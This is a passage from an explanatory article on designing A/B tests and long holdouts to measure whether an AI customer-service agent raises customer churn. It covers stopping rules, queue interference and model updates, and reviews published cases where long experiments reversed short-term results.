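Delayed outcomes also make the results of successive checks overlap, because the same customers appear in them repeatedly. *Let Them Peek* (Perini, Garrard and colleagues, 2026) shows that treating each day's data as new makes a test stop too readily, and corrects for the overlap using past experiments in which both groups received the same service. Ho and Thomas avoid the overlap by giving every customer a fixed observation window and adding them to the analysis only when the window closes. For six-month churn, a customer who first contacts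 support in January enters the analysis in July.

Sequential tests also save less time when outcomes are slow. Perini and colleagues cut the average length of experiments at Meta from 14 days to about 8, and at Atlassian the median saving in sample size was 45.5%. Suppose a company enrols 3,000 customers per group each month from January to May. The first six-month results arrive at the end of July, after it has enrolled everyone. Stopping then instead of in November shortens the test by four months but doesn't reduce the number of customers enrolled. Early checks can still limit how long a harmful agent keeps running.

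A test that stops early is likely to overestimate the effect, because tests are more likely to stop early when chance has exaggerated it. A company that restricts its agent after an alarming first check therefore shouldn't use that check's estimate of the loss in its financial forecast.

### A rule fixed in advance

Tyson, Pedroza and colleagues (2016), in *Stopping guidelines for an effectiveness trial*, complain that medical researchers often leave their rules for ending a trial vague or don't write them down at all. A company has even more reason to write its rule down, since the people who read the results may have bonuses that depend on the agent. With a tolerable loss of 1 point and the enrolment plan above, the rule could be:

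| Decision | Evidence required | When the company may take it |
|---|---|---|
| Expand the agent to more contacts | 97.5% confidence that the rise in churn is below 1 point | Only at the final analysis in November |
| Restrict the agent to fewer contacts | 80% confidence that the rise is above 1 point | At any monthly check from July |
| Keep testing at the present scale | Neither of these | At every check |

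At the final analysis, with 15,000 customers per group, the company would expand the agent's use if the estimated rise were below about 0.3 points and restrict it if the rise were above about 1.3 points. The estimate of 0.6 points falls between these thresholds, so the company leaves the agent's use unchanged.

The rule requires stronger evidence to expand the agent's use than to restrict it. Suppose the agent actually raises churn by 2 points. At the July check, with 3,000 customers per group, the company has about a 65% chance of restricting it. If restricting required 97.5% confidence, as expanding does, that chance would be about 24%, and the agent would probably keep running for at least another month.

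The weaker standard produces more false alarms, but few of them affect harmless agents. An agent with no effect on churn has only about a 2% chance of being restricted over all five checks, because its estimated loss would have to exceed 1 point by a clear margin. An agent that truly raises churn by 0.5 points, and so still earns the company $3 per customer, has up to a 16% chance. An agent that raises churn by exactly 1 point is much more likely to be restricted, but restricting it costs the company almost nothing because the agent only breaks even.

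The monthly checks can only restrict an agent, so they also don't make it easier for a harmful one to expand. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) proves that under Spotify's decision rule, adding tests for deterioration can only lower the chance of wrongly releasing a change. If the company also wanted to use the checks to expand an agent early, each one would be another chance for a harmful agent to pass by luck, and the company would need a sequential test.

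Medical trials differ on whether stopping for harm should take less evidence than stopping for benefit. The protocol for *Aspirin to target arterial events in chronic kidney disease (ATTACK)*, a trial of aspirin in kidney patients, says it should, because patient safety comes first. By contrast, *DOuble SEquential External Defibrillation for Refractory Ventricular Fibrillation (DOSE VF)*, a cardiac arrest trial, would stop for harm only if a result that bad had less than a 0.05% probability of arising by chance. In *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing*, Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian (2022) insist on strict control of false alarms when Netflix deploys software, because each false alarm creates work for engineers and delays a release.

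With a service agent, the case for an asymmetric decision rule depends on which mistake the company can undo. If it restricts a good agent, it loses some savings but can restore the agent a few months later. Expanding a bad agent is harder to reverse, because the company may dismiss the workers who could have replaced it, and customers who have left rarely come back. But restricting should mean giving the agent fewer kinds of contact while the random comparison continues, because a company that switches the agent off completely will never learn whether the alarm was false.

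The company also has to decide what to do if the November result is unclear. If the true rise is 0.6 points, it would need about 90,600 customers per group for an 80% chance of showing that the loss is below 1 point, and it may not have that many. It also can't extend the test just because the trend looks promising. Ho and Thomas note that doing so invalidates the error rate of a group sequential test unless the analysis corrects for it. Any extension should be in the original plan, with a stricter standard at both analyses. Without a planned extension, the agent should stay at its present scale.

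One reasonable objection to this caution is that a company that cared only about average profit would expand. At an estimated rise of 0.6 points, the company expects to earn $2.40 per customer after accounting for the departures. If it had no prior view about the size of the effect, it would put the chance that the agent loses money at only about 13%.

Alcain and colleagues propose a rule closer to this way of thinking. They calculate an expected loss by multiplying the probability of harm by its average size if it occurs. The rule blocks changes with a high expected loss, sends those with a moderate loss to human reviewers, and lets the rest go ahead. It handles small pilots sensibly. If a pilot with 200 customers per group shows no difference, the expected loss is still 1.2 points because the true effect could be large.

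They tested the rule on 17 past experiments at Meta. A committee had launched 14 of the changes and blocked three. With a suitable threshold, the rule matched every decision. When they set the threshold for each experiment using only the other 16, it matched all the launches and two of the three blocks. This shows that the rule can reproduce a committee's decisions, but not that those decisions were right, and three blocked experiments are very few. An expected-loss rule is most attractive for changes that a company can easily reverse. For a large expansion of an agent's use, the stricter rule seems wiser, partly because the agent will handle new kinds of contact and its effect on churn may get worse.

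Tracking several outcomes makes it harder for a harmless agent to pass. If it must pass tests on three independent outcomes, each with 80% power, it passes all three only 51% of the time. With ten outcomes, the figure is below 11%. Schultzberg and colleagues show that the company should raise the power of each test and can leave the significance level alone, because requiring more passes doesn't make a harmful agent more likely to get through. With three outcomes, each test needs about 93% power to give a harmless agent an 80% chance of passing them all, which takes roughly 53% more customers. The tests that can restrict the agent need a stricter significance level instead, because any one of them could raise a false alarm.

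The tolerable loss should also apply to the combined effect of all updates to the agent, not separately to each new version. Suppose a company updates its agent four times, each update adds 0.3 points to churn, and the company compares each version only with the one before. Every update could pass a 1-point limit, yet churn would end up 1.2 points higher than with the original service. To catch this, the company has to keep comparing the latest version with customers who still get the original service.

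## Designing and running a long holdout

Keeping a group of customers on the original service is fairly easy for two weeks but difficult for a year. Customers open new accounts, managers reassign the workers who ran the old service, and the vendor replaces the model behind the agent.

### Three kinds of holdout

The broadband company needs a single-feature holdout, which withholds only the agent. Held-out customers still get new prices, new products and every other change, so a lasting difference in churn between them and other customers points to the agent as the cause.

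In an overall holdout, one group of customers gets none of the changes a company introduces after a certain date. *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* describes one at Facebook, which keeps a group of users out of all its tests to measure the tests' combined long-term effect. This could suit a service company that automates its chat, phone menus and billing emails in the same year. If each change raised churn by 0.3 percentage points, separate tests might miss all three, while the overall holdout would show a rise of about 0.9 points. But the company wouldn't know which change to reverse.

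In a delayed rollout, every customer gets the agent, but at a randomly assigned time. Half might start in January and half in July. Customers are less likely to object to this design, and it gives a clean six-month comparison. After July, nobody remains on the old service, so the company can no longer measure the agent's full effect. It can still compare January starters with July starters to measure the effect of the extra six months.

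LinkedIn's experience suggests that companies should not run long holdouts by default. *SQR* (2018), a paper on how LinkedIn tests changes, reports that most of the company's long holdouts taught it nothing. The paper recommends long holdouts when an effect takes time to build, when users need time to discover a feature, or when a large early gain is about to be included in the financial forecast. A service agent expected to produce big savings usually meets the last condition and may well meet the first.

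### Setting up and running the test

The company first decides what to randomise. For churn, the best unit is usually the customer rather than the worker, because one customer may reach workers from both groups, as can happen on Taobao. Randomising by queue, such as billing or repairs, compares customers with different problems.

Randomising regions stops the two groups from sharing staff if each region has its own team, but most companies have few regions. Suppose a company has 20, gives the agent to ten, and finds that churn normally varies between regions with a standard deviation of one percentage point. The standard error of the difference between the two halves is then at least

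√(1²/10 + 1²/10) ≈ 0.45 points

The company could reliably detect only a rise in churn of about 1.25 points or more, however many customers each region has. Adjusting for each region's churn in the previous year would help it detect smaller rises.

Next, the company fixes each customer's group for the whole test. It can combine the account number with a name for the test, use a hash function to turn the result into an apparently random number, and hold out customers whose numbers fall in the bottom tenth of the range. Every channel can then compute the same group for the same account. Members of a household should share a group because they share a contract and talk to each other.

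The test has to last long enough for customers to use the agent several times and then have a chance to leave. Customers in the Taobao study contacted support about once every eleven weeks. If such a customer leaves after three bad chats, the third will come about 33 weeks into the test, and a contract may delay the departure by months more.

In *Measuring Long-term Impact of Ads on LinkedIn Feed*, Yan, Tiwana and colleagues (2019) found that less active members took longer to adjust to a change in the number of adverts. Most of the long-term effects had not levelled off after three months. Customers who rarely need help will probably also be slow to form a view of an agent, so a company with many such customers should plan a holdout of a year or more.

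Preserving the old service means keeping waiting times, opening hours and workers' training roughly as they would have been without the agent. Changes the company would have made anyway, such as relaxing its refund rules, should apply to both groups. Otherwise, the test will mix up the effect of the agent with the effect of more generous refunds.

For every contact, the company records the customer's assigned group, the service they actually received, the channel, the agent's version and the wait for a human. *Operational Dosage* (2024), a paper on capacity limits in experiments, points out that trials of services usually don't report how they planned capacity or what level of service people received. Without those records, nobody can tell whether held-out customers got the old service or an unusually slow version of it.

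The company should also count the customers in both groups regularly. If 60,000 customers enter the test, each with a 10% chance of being held out, the holdout should usually contain between about 5,850 and 6,150 customers. A count of 5,700 almost certainly means that the software is assigning customers incorrectly, and the company should find out why before it looks at churn.

Finally, the company compares customers by the group they were assigned to, whether or not they used the agent. Some customers in the agent group will insist on a human, and some in the holdout will reach the agent by accident. Switching these customers to the other group would undo the randomisation, because people who insist on a human differ from those who don't. Suppose 80% of the agent group and 10% of the holdout use the agent, and using it raises churn by 1 percentage point. The measured difference between the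 groups is then 0.7 points. Dividing this by 0.7, the gap in use, recovers the 1 point. This correction assumes that the agent affects only the people who use it, so it fails if some customers leave because they were offered the agent, even if they never used it.

### Measuring what customers have learned

A difference in churn shows how many customers an agent has driven away, but customers may lose trust in it well before they leave. Hohnhold and colleagues at Google faced a similar problem when they studied whether months of poor search adverts made people less willing to click. The number of clicks also depended directly on how many adverts Google showed and how it ranked them. Seasons and system updates changed that direct effect from week to week, often by more than the learned effect. The researchers found it basically impossible to correct for this with a statistical model, so they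 changed the experiment.

Their solution was to treat both groups alike after the test. One group saw the old settings, A, and the other saw the new settings, B, typically for about three months. Then both groups saw A. Because the pages were now the same, any remaining difference came from what people had learned:

learned effect = (click rate of the former B group − click rate of the A group) ÷ click rate of the A group

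The researchers also showed both groups the same settings before the test, to check that they started out alike.

The drawback was that no results arrived until the test was over. To follow learning as it happened, the researchers compared people who had seen B for different lengths of time. Each day they drew a fresh random set of users from a large pool that normally saw A, and showed them B for that day only. On any given day, both these newcomers and the long-standing B group saw B:

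learned effect on day *t* = (click rate of the long-exposed group − click rate of the newcomers) ÷ click rate of the newcomers

Hohnhold and colleagues tracked ten changes to the advertising system in this way. The learned effects approached their final levels along curves of roughly this form:

learned effect on day *t* = final effect × (1 − e^(−*kt*))

Here *k* is the learning rate, which was about the same for all ten changes. If half the final effect appears by day 30, 87.5% appears by day 90.

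The effect on revenue follows from a formula that Yan and colleagues adapted from Google's:

revenue = visits × adverts per visit × clicks per advert × price per click

If Google showed 10% more adverts and nothing else changed, revenue would rise by 10%. If people then learned to click 12% less often, revenue would be 1.10 × 0.88 = 0.968 times its original level, a loss of about 3%. Strong learned effects of this kind led Google to halve the number of search adverts on smartphones, as described earlier. In 2011, Google had already changed its advert ranking to give more weight to whether people were satisfied after clicking.

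Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015) report in *Focus on the Long-Term* that learning depended on the relevance of the adverts and the quality of the pages they linked to. They used this to predict long-term effects from short tests, but found the effects of changes to the page's design much harder to predict. Replacing a human with an agent differs even more from changing the number of adverts than a page redesign does. A deployer can copy Google's method of measuring learning, but it shouldn't assume that its own effects will be the same size or appear at the same speed.

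Drawing new users every day also requires a very large pool. When LinkedIn used the method, it kept about a million members at each advert density and drew new users from about 50 million others, who saw the test density only 0.42% of the time. A service company with far fewer contacts can instead move customers to the agent in monthly steps. Suppose the broadband company gives most customers the agent in January and moves a random part of the holdout to it in July. If 24% of the January starters ask for a human in their first message in July, compared with 15% of the July starters, the January group has learned to avoid the agent over the extra six months.

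Someone who dislikes Google's adverts will probably search again tomorrow, but a broadband customer who left in April won't contact support in July. A comparison of July's service contacts therefore covers only customers who stayed and needed help. It probably understates the damage, so the company also has to count everyone who has left since January.

*Novelty and Primacy* offers a method that needs only two groups:

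learned effect in month *t* = (agent group in month *t* − agent group in month 1) − (holdout in month *t* − holdout in month 1)

For example, if the agent group's average number of contacts rises by 0.3 a month and the holdout's by 0.1, learning accounts for the difference of 0.2. Microsoft used this method on its MSN home page, where it had replaced a button for Outlook.com with one for a mail app. Clicks on the button rose by 28%, which looked like success, but the gain shrank rapidly from day to day. The researchers think people kept clicking because they expected the old button. Microsoft stopped the experiment early to avoid annoying them.

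The two-group method is more precise than moving customers in steps, because it doesn't split them into many small groups. The stepped design's standard error is almost twice as large with six monthly steps and a correlation of 0.5 between a customer's behaviour in different months. But the two-group method assumes that the agent's direct effect stays constant. If the vendor installs a better model in April, the improvement will look like something customers learned. The stepped design avoids this error because both groups use the same version on the day of the comparison.

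### When both groups share the human workers

Interference is probably the biggest threat to a service holdout. Suppose a human team can handle 110 contacts an hour and receives 100. In a standard queueing model, the average wait among customers who have to wait at all is

wait in hours = 1 ÷ (contacts the team can handle per hour − contacts that arrive per hour)

This gives a tenth of an hour, or six minutes. The company then offers the agent to 90% of customers. The agent finishes two-thirds of their contacts and escalates the rest, so the human team now receives 40 contacts an hour, 10 from the holdout and 30 from escalations.

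What happens next depends on staffing. In the table, the wait times come from the formula and the churn rates are invented. If the wait time had stayed at six minutes, the agent would have raised churn from 10.0% to 10.5%.

| Contacts the human team can handle per hour | Average wait | Churn in the holdout | Churn with the agent | Apparent effect of the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110 (no cuts) | 51 seconds | 9.6% | 10.5% | +0.9 points |
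| 50 | 6 minutes | 10.0% | 10.5% | +0.5 points |
| 45 | 12 minutes | 10.8% | 10.5% | −0.3 points |

With no staff cuts, held-out customers get faster service than anyone had before the launch, and the agent looks almost twice as harmful as it is. With deep cuts, held-out customers wait twice as long as before, and the agent appears to reduce churn. (In practice, escalated customers wait in the same queue, so churn in the agent group would move in the same direction, though probably by less.)

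Staffing 45 workers instead of 50, an error of only 10%, is enough to double the wait. This error is easy to make because escalated contacts tend to take longer than the average contact did before, so each worker can handle fewer.

Giving held-out customers their own team is an expensive solution. A team with a tenth of the old capacity could handle 11 contacts an hour and would receive 10, so the average wait would be an hour. To keep the wait at six minutes, the team would need to be able to handle 20 an hour, and its workers would be idle half the time unless they had other work. A shared queue is usually more practical if the company checks the wait every week and adjusts staffing to keep it close to the old level.

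*Unbiased Experiments in Congested Networks* (2021) describes a similar error at Netflix. When the company limited the quality of its video streams across whole networks, congestion fell on some of them. An A/B test of the same limit showed almost no reduction, presumably because the two groups shared the same networks and congestion fell for both.

Li, Johari and colleagues (2023), in *Experimenting Under Stochastic Congestion*, divide such effects into two parts. In their model, customers see a price and the length of a queue and decide whether to join. A higher price has a direct effect, because fewer people join at any given queue length. It also has an indirect effect, because the queue becomes shorter and changes later customers' decisions. Adding up over all queue lengths,

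total effect = Σ (change in joining rate × share of time at that length) + Σ (change in share of time × joining rate at that length)

Customers who share a queue face the same queue length whichever price they see, so an ordinary comparison between them misses any effect of price on queue length. Likewise, if an agent changes how busy the human workers are, comparing customers who share those workers misses the effects of that change.

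Delivery and ride-hailing platforms often get round this with a switchback experiment, which alternates between turning a change on and off for everyone. This works because the extra congestion clears quickly after each switch, but a customer's loss of trust may last longer. Someone who leaves in June may have dealt with the agent in March and a human in April, and a switchback can't show which of them caused the departure. A company could still run one for a few weeks to measure how the agent affects waiting times before it sets staffing levels for the long holdout.

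Li and colleagues also show how to estimate the total effect without switching the whole system, by randomising individual customers and recording the queue length each one faces. But the calculation relies on a fairly simple queueing model and estimates how many customers join a queue, so it doesn't measure how many leave the company months later.

### Lost identities, missing customers and seasons

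Dmitriev, Frasca and colleagues (2016), in *Pitfalls of Long-Term Online Controlled Experiments*, warn that problems with the data can affect the results of a long test more than the change being tested does. Many websites recognise people by a cookie, a small file in the browser, and someone who deletes it may land in the other group on the next visit. Microsoft advises using cookie-based identities only for short experiments.

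If each month 5% of customers lose the identifier that links them to their group and get a new group at random, about 26% will have lost it at least once within six months. If the effect depends on a customer's original group, a real difference of 1 point will then appear as about 0.74 points.

Lost identities also make churn harder to measure. A shopper who checks out with a new email address looks like one customer leaving and another arriving. If this happens equally often in both groups, it mostly adds noise. But if the agent asks people to log in and the human workers don't, the firm will be able to track more customers in the agent group, and the agent will seem to improve retention. Subscription firms can avoid most of this problem by tracking billing accounts. Shops can match payment cards and delivery addresses, as long as they apply the same rules to both groups.

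Unequal dropout distorts any measure that covers only the remaining customers. Suppose two groups of 10,000 customers each have 8,000 happy customers who rate the service 4 out of 5 and 2,000 unhappy ones who rate it 2. The average is 3.6 in both. If the agent drives away 1,000 of the unhappy customers in its group, the average among those who remain rises to 3.78, although nobody has become happier. *Novelty and Primacy* recommends filling in missing values with zero where that makes sense, so a customer who has left counts as spending nothing and stays in the average. A missing satisfaction score can't be filled in this way, so the company should report average satisfaction alongside churn.

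Sorting customers by how often they have used the agent creates a similar bias. In the MSN experiment, the people who returned on five days were probably the most loyal users, so a trend across days of use could reflect their loyalty rather than anything they had learned. In customer service, people with five contacts are more likely to have a fault that nobody can fix. Comparing customers by time since assignment avoids this bias.

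Seasons affect both groups, so a busy December doesn't by itself bias the comparison, but the agent's effect may vary by season. It might handle delivery questions well in December and disputed returns badly in January, so a test from September to December would miss the worst month. The simplest remedy is to run the test for a full year, and the next best is to repeat a shorter test in another season.

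Leakage between channels is common because companies often test one channel at a time. LinkedIn changed the number of adverts only in its mobile app, so members who also used its website, which showed the default number, were less exposed to the change. Conversely, a held-out chat customer who phones and reaches a voice agent is no longer on the old service. The company should therefore apply the assignment to chat, phone and email together. If it can't, it should at least record which channels each customer used.

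### When the vendor replaces the model during the test

A year is a long time for an AI agent. The vendor may replace the underlying model more than once, while the deployer keeps changing its instructions and the documents it draws on. Sigerson and colleagues list this among the open problems of long experiments, because many of them test something that changes as they go along. They suggest writing a customer's outcome as

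*Y*(*Z*₁, *Z*₂, …, *Z*ₜ)

where each *Z* is the version in use during one period. The outcome in December may depend on the version in January as well as the current one.

One option is to freeze the agent for the whole test. This makes the result easier to interpret, but by the end the company may no longer want the version it tested. The vendor may also retire the old model, and leaving a known fault in place for the sake of an experiment would be hard to justify.

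The alternative is to let the agent change and compare the whole sequence of versions with the old service. This is the better choice for most deployers, because they are deciding whether to keep using an agent that will go on changing. However, the result averages over the versions, so a harmful first version and a helpful third one could cancel out, and the company might conclude that the agent never had an effect.

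The company can partly separate the effects of different versions by giving each new one to a random half of the agent group a few weeks before the other half. This will catch a sudden fall in the audited resolution rate, but not a slow loss of customers. The company can also move part of the holdout to the agent after a major update. Suppose version 3 arrives in July, and over the next six months 5.0% of the remaining holdout leave, compared with 5.1% of the customers moved to the agent in July and 5.6% of those who have had it since January. Version 3 is then probably close to harmless for people who have never used the agent, and most of the damage among the January starters probably comes from earlier versions. Those versions may have done more damage than these figures show, because the customers who disliked them most had already left by July.

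Some agents change even when nobody updates them, because they learn from new conversations. If an agent learns from what human workers write to held-out customers, the test depends on examples that will no longer be produced when the holdout ends. Training the agent only on its own conversations would avoid that, but Sigerson and colleagues warn that separating the data can itself make the test differ from the system after launch.

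### Cost and fairness

The most common objection to a holdout is that it gives up savings. In the earlier sample-size example, the company would hold out about 8,300 customers who use support. At $6 saved per customer over six months, this costs about $50,000, plus the expense of running two services. But if the agent raised churn by 2 points, it would lose the company $12 for every $6 it saved. Across all 60,000 support users, that is a net loss of $360,000 every six months.

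Leaving aside the expense of running two services, the holdout is worth running if the company puts the chance of such a loss above about 14% and would otherwise keep the agent for another six months. If it would keep the agent for two more years, the threshold falls to about 3.5%. The participants in Sigerson and colleagues' workshop also thought that at least some long experiments were worthwhile, partly because a company needs them to check its forecasts of long-run effects.

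A manager may reasonably object that a holdout is wasteful if the evidence for the agent already includes retention or customers' own results. If the evidence covers only handle time and resolution rate, the long-term outcomes the holdout is meant to test have not been measured.

A holdout raises a fairness concern because chance can give some customers worse service without their consent. But when the company doesn't know which service is worse, neither group has an obvious grievance, and the customers at risk may well be those with the agent. Launching the agent to everyone also exposes customers to an unproven service, and leaves no comparison group that could reveal the harm. Companies also routinely change their service without asking permission, though this is a weaker defense when people can't go elsewhere, as with benefit claimants. An office that serves such people should tell them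 about the trial and let someone outside the project review it.

A company should not withhold a service that is clearly better on something important just to run a holdout. If the old service closes at six and the agent can block a stolen card at midnight, every customer should be able to use the agent for that. The company can exclude such urgent contacts from both groups before the test starts, though the results will then not apply to them. Customers in either group should also be able to ask for a human, and the analysis can still count them in their assigned group.

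A delayed rollout answers much of the fairness objection when an organisation can't serve everyone at once. If a benefits office can move only 2,000 claimants a month to a new agent, choosing them by lottery is at least as fair as starting with those who live nearest the head office. The office should still decide in advance what evidence about people on either service would make it stop early.

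## How often long experiments overturn short ones

A year-long holdout is worth running only if later results sometimes differ enough from early ones to change a decision. Online platforms have the most experience with this, and the best current summary is a workshop paper by Sigerson and colleagues, which draws on 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. Most of the experts did not consider sign reversals a common problem. They thought published accounts make reversals look more common than they are, because a reversal makes a more interesting story. But Sigerson and colleagues acknowledge that systematic public evidence is scarce. Their conclusion rests on the experts' judgement and about a dozen published examples.

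### Tests in which the direction held

The largest published comparison comes from Netflix. In *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) examined 200 tests of Netflix's recommendation algorithms, covering 1,098 altered versions. They predicted a metric's 63-day average from its first 14 days, and assumed that Netflix would launch any version with a significant improvement. Decisions based on the 14-day predictions matched those based on the full 63 days about 95% of the time.

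The 95% agreement is less impressive than it sounds, because most versions made no detectable difference. At 63 days, about 79% of the results were not significant in either direction. The 14-day method identified 65% of the versions worth launching, and 79% of its picks were right. Together with the 95% agreement, these figures imply that only about one version in ten was worth launching, so a rule of never launching anything would have matched the 63-day decision about 90% of the time.

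The 14-day method never picked a version that was significantly worse at 63 days, which matters more to a company worried about harm. By the same arithmetic, more than a hundred versions were significantly worse, so the method had many chances to make that mistake. However, 63 days is only nine weeks, and the 63-day average includes the first 14 days. A version that raised the metric by 1% for two weeks would have to lower it by almost 0.3% for the next seven weeks before the average effect turned negative.

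Kohavi and colleagues at Microsoft looked for experiments in which a significant gain became a significant loss, or the reverse, as users got used to a change. They found none. More often, significant gains grew over time and significant losses got worse.

They also explain why people so often think they are seeing a reversal. In a three-week test of a change that does nothing, the first day's result has a 67% chance of falling outside the range that contains 95% of final results. As more data arrive, the average drifts back towards zero, which looks like a trend. One of the paper's charts shows a loss shrinking steadily towards zero over four days in a test where both groups got the same thing.

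Microsoft's criterion is strict because it requires a significant result at both the start and the end of an experiment. For visits per user, one of Bing's main measures, Kohavi and colleagues found that running a test longer barely narrows the confidence interval, because the differences between users grow as data accumulates. A real reversal in how often people come back could therefore easily miss significance at the start or the end.

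In some much longer experiments, the effects also stayed in the same direction. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on an earlier workshop where several platforms described keeping some users for months or years on a feed sorted mainly by time instead of by predicted clicks and likes. Those users spent less time on the platform throughout. In one Facebook test, the drop was 3% after ten days and still growing when the test ended. In a separate Facebook experiment in 2020, the drop averaged 20% over three months. Twitter set up a similar group in 2016, and a 2022 paper found that users in it still saw about 38% fewer posts a day than other users.

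### Four reversals

Sigerson and colleagues name three areas where reversals are more likely. Game companies can press players to spend more, which raises revenue until the players leave. Travel sites can misjudge a new pricing rule because the best price for a night depends on how far ahead guests book, and a short test captures an unrepresentative mix of bookings. The third area, changes to the quality or relevance of what users see, accounts for most of the published examples and is the closest to customer service.

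| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook sent users only the relevant notifications | Time spent fell | Time spent was higher than in the comparison group after a year |
| Facebook removed some quality rules from a random group's feeds | Posts seen rose by about 0.4% after a month | Overall activity was lower after two years |
| YouTube made "trashy" and tabloid-style videos less prominent | Watch time fell by 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time was higher than in the comparison group after three months |
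| Bing deliberately gave users worse search results | Visits per user rose for three days | Visits per user were significantly lower after almost two weeks |

In each case, people used the service more at first when its quality was lower, but less later on. To explain this, Cunningham and colleagues cite a finding by participants from many platforms that the items with the most clicks and shares often score badly on quality. In the Facebook feed experiment, the rules that mattered most had held back clickbait and pages that exist mainly to carry adverts. Without those rules, users had more to click on, and they presumably took much longer to tire of it.

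The evidence for the first three cases is thin. Sigerson and colleagues give no figures for the notification experiment. Cunningham and colleagues take the one-month result for Facebook's feed from an internal company document and the two-year result from a 2023 book by the journalist Jeff Horwitz. The YouTube figures come from a YouTube executive quoted in another book. None of these accounts gives the size of the later effect, at least as the two workshop papers report them. The two early effects with published sizes were tiny, and an effect of half a percent is much easier to overturn than one of 10%.

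Kohavi and colleagues see little value in extending a test that shows a significant loss after a couple of weeks. They are probably right for most changes, but a team that followed this advice might have abandoned YouTube's change before its benefits appeared.

### What happened when Bing made its results worse

*Evaluating and Predicting User Engagement Change with Degraded Search Relevance* (Song, Shi and Fu, 2013) gives a full account of Bing's experiment. The experiment ran for 47 days from January to March 2011 and involved 2.2 million users in the United States. About half got an older, weaker ranking program. When they searched for "yahoo email", for example, the first result was Yahoo's home page instead of the email page.

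Visits per user rose for three days and then gradually declined. Song and colleagues call the early rise significant in their conclusion but don't state its size, so this may not count as a reversal by Microsoft's strict standard. Over the whole experiment, users shown the worse search results were active on 0.335% fewer days, but there was no sign that more of them had stopped using Bing altogether.

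The fall in quality was obvious from the first day. Users needed over 2% more queries per visit, and a smaller share of searches ended in a useful click. Only a team that judged the change by the number of visits would have thought it was going well.

Many users in the test barely noticed the change, because the top three results often stayed the same. Song and colleagues therefore looked separately at about 5,000 people in each group who first made one of the badly affected searches after the third week. Among those with the worse ranking, visits soon fell by about 5%, and by as much as 20% on the worst day. The share of their searches that looked for a known website, such as Facebook, rose by about a quarter. Their click rate fell during the first week and then recovered, because they were now making easier searches.

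A service company could easily misread the same pattern. Suppose customers learn that an AI agent is useless for billing disputes but fine for questions about opening hours. They bring it fewer disputes, so its resolution rate rises, and the company concludes that the agent has improved. Comparing results within each type of contact would reveal the mistake, as in the earlier example of easy and hard contacts.

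The damage also outlasted the poor service. Kohavi and colleagues describe a 47-day Bing experiment, possibly the same one, in which the two groups converged only in about the third week after it ended. In another case, a bug gave some users a very bad experience, and their visits had not fully recovered three months later.

### Effects that grow or shrink

A long experiment can overturn a decision based on a short one by finding a larger effect in the same direction. *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment on almost 35 million listeners to Pandora, an American internet radio service. Pandora randomly assigned each listener to one of nine levels of advertising for 21 months. The highest level had more than twice as many adverts as the lowest. Listeners who heard more adverts listened for fewer hours, and the effect was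 three times as large as a month-long experiment would have suggested.

The company in the earlier example saves $6 per customer over six months by using a service agent, and loses $600 for each departure. If an early test finds that the agent raises departures by 0.4 percentage points, that costs $2.40 per customer, so the agent appears to earn $3.60. If the effect later triples, as it did at Pandora, the cost rises to $7.20 and the agent loses the company $1.20 per customer. The early test would have correctly shown that the agent raises churn, but underestimated the increase enough to make the agent look profitable. A company with only a month or two of churn data should therefore check whether it would still keep the agent if the loss from churn were three times as large.

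Different outcomes can also settle at different speeds. *Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues* describes a second Pandora experiment, in which the company varied the number of adverts for more than seven million users over 18 months. The effect on listening took more than a year to stabilise, while the effect on paid subscriptions took less than six months. Customers may therefore still be changing how much they use a service after its churn figures level off.

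Other effects shrink or grow over time. Pinterest, a site for collecting and sharing images, tested badges, the small numbers on an app's icon that signal something new. According to Sigerson and colleagues, badges raised the number of daily users by 7% at first and by 2.5% later on, in an experiment that lasted more than a year. The badges were still worth having, but a forecast based on the first result would have been nearly three times the later effect. When YouTube made the recommendations on its home page more varied, the number of people who watched at least one video a day increased, and the increase kept growing over more than four months.

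The experts disagreed about how much these shifts matter. One platform discards the first few days of data to avoid novelty effects, while some participants thought such effects seldom change a decision. Both may be right for their own products. If a change clearly helps and costs nothing to run, the exact size of its effect is unimportant. The size matters much more for an AI agent that saves money but loses customers, because the company has to compare the savings with the losses.

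### Facebook without adverts

Sometimes a long experiment does not find the harm that people expected. Facebook kept a random 0.5% of its users almost free of adverts from the day they joined. *Experiment Registration for The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* gives the experiment's dates as July 2013 to June 2025. If adverts gradually made people value Facebook less, a difference between these users and the others should have built up over those years.

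In 2022, Collis and colleagues surveyed 53,166 Facebook users in 13 countries, some who saw adverts and some who didn't. They asked each person whether they would give up Facebook for a month in return for a particular sum, between $5 and $100 in the United States. They carried out a random 2% of the choices, so people had a reason to answer honestly. The median user without adverts wanted $31.95, and the median user with adverts wanted $31.04. The difference was not significant, and its 95% interval ran from $3.06 less with adverts to $1.25 more.

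This is better evidence than most null results because the interval rules out a loss of more than about 10%. The result could reassure a company that had set its limit for a tolerable loss at 10%, but not one that had set it at 5%, or about $1.60.

The survey also covered only people who had used Facebook in the past month. It missed anyone the adverts had driven away by 2022, so the result doesn't show that adverts drove no users away. People who saw adverts spent 9.4% less time on Facebook in the week before the survey. Collis and colleagues suggest that adverts may have sent them to other websites, and argue that time spent is a poor measure of how much people benefit. That is reasonable, but a company that cared mainly about usage would have considered 9.4% a large loss. Four of the seven researchers worked for Meta, Facebook's owner, and another had worked there during the research.

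### Why nobody knows the true rate

Sigerson and colleagues note that teams usually end an ordinary experiment once it shows a very large effect, good or bad, and reserve long holdouts for the changes they consider most important. The experiments that companies extend are therefore not a random sample. Teams end experiments on obviously bad changes soonest, so platforms know less about how losses develop than about how gains do.

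Tests with good early results leave a larger gap in the evidence, because the company usually launches the change to everyone, as Alibaba did, and loses the comparison group. Since an early gain can mask a slow harm, a platform could run thousands of tests, launch several changes that later drove users away, and never record a reversal.

Short tests also over-represent heavy users, because people who don't visit during the test never enter it. If occasional users react differently, the long-run effect on everyone may differ from the short-run effect even if no individual's reaction changes over time. All of this could make reversals look rarer than they are, but they also look more common in print because surprising results are more appealing to publish. Nobody has measured either bias, so we can't yet estimate what percentage of short experiments are overturned, even if reversals seem rare.

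### How far this applies to AI agents

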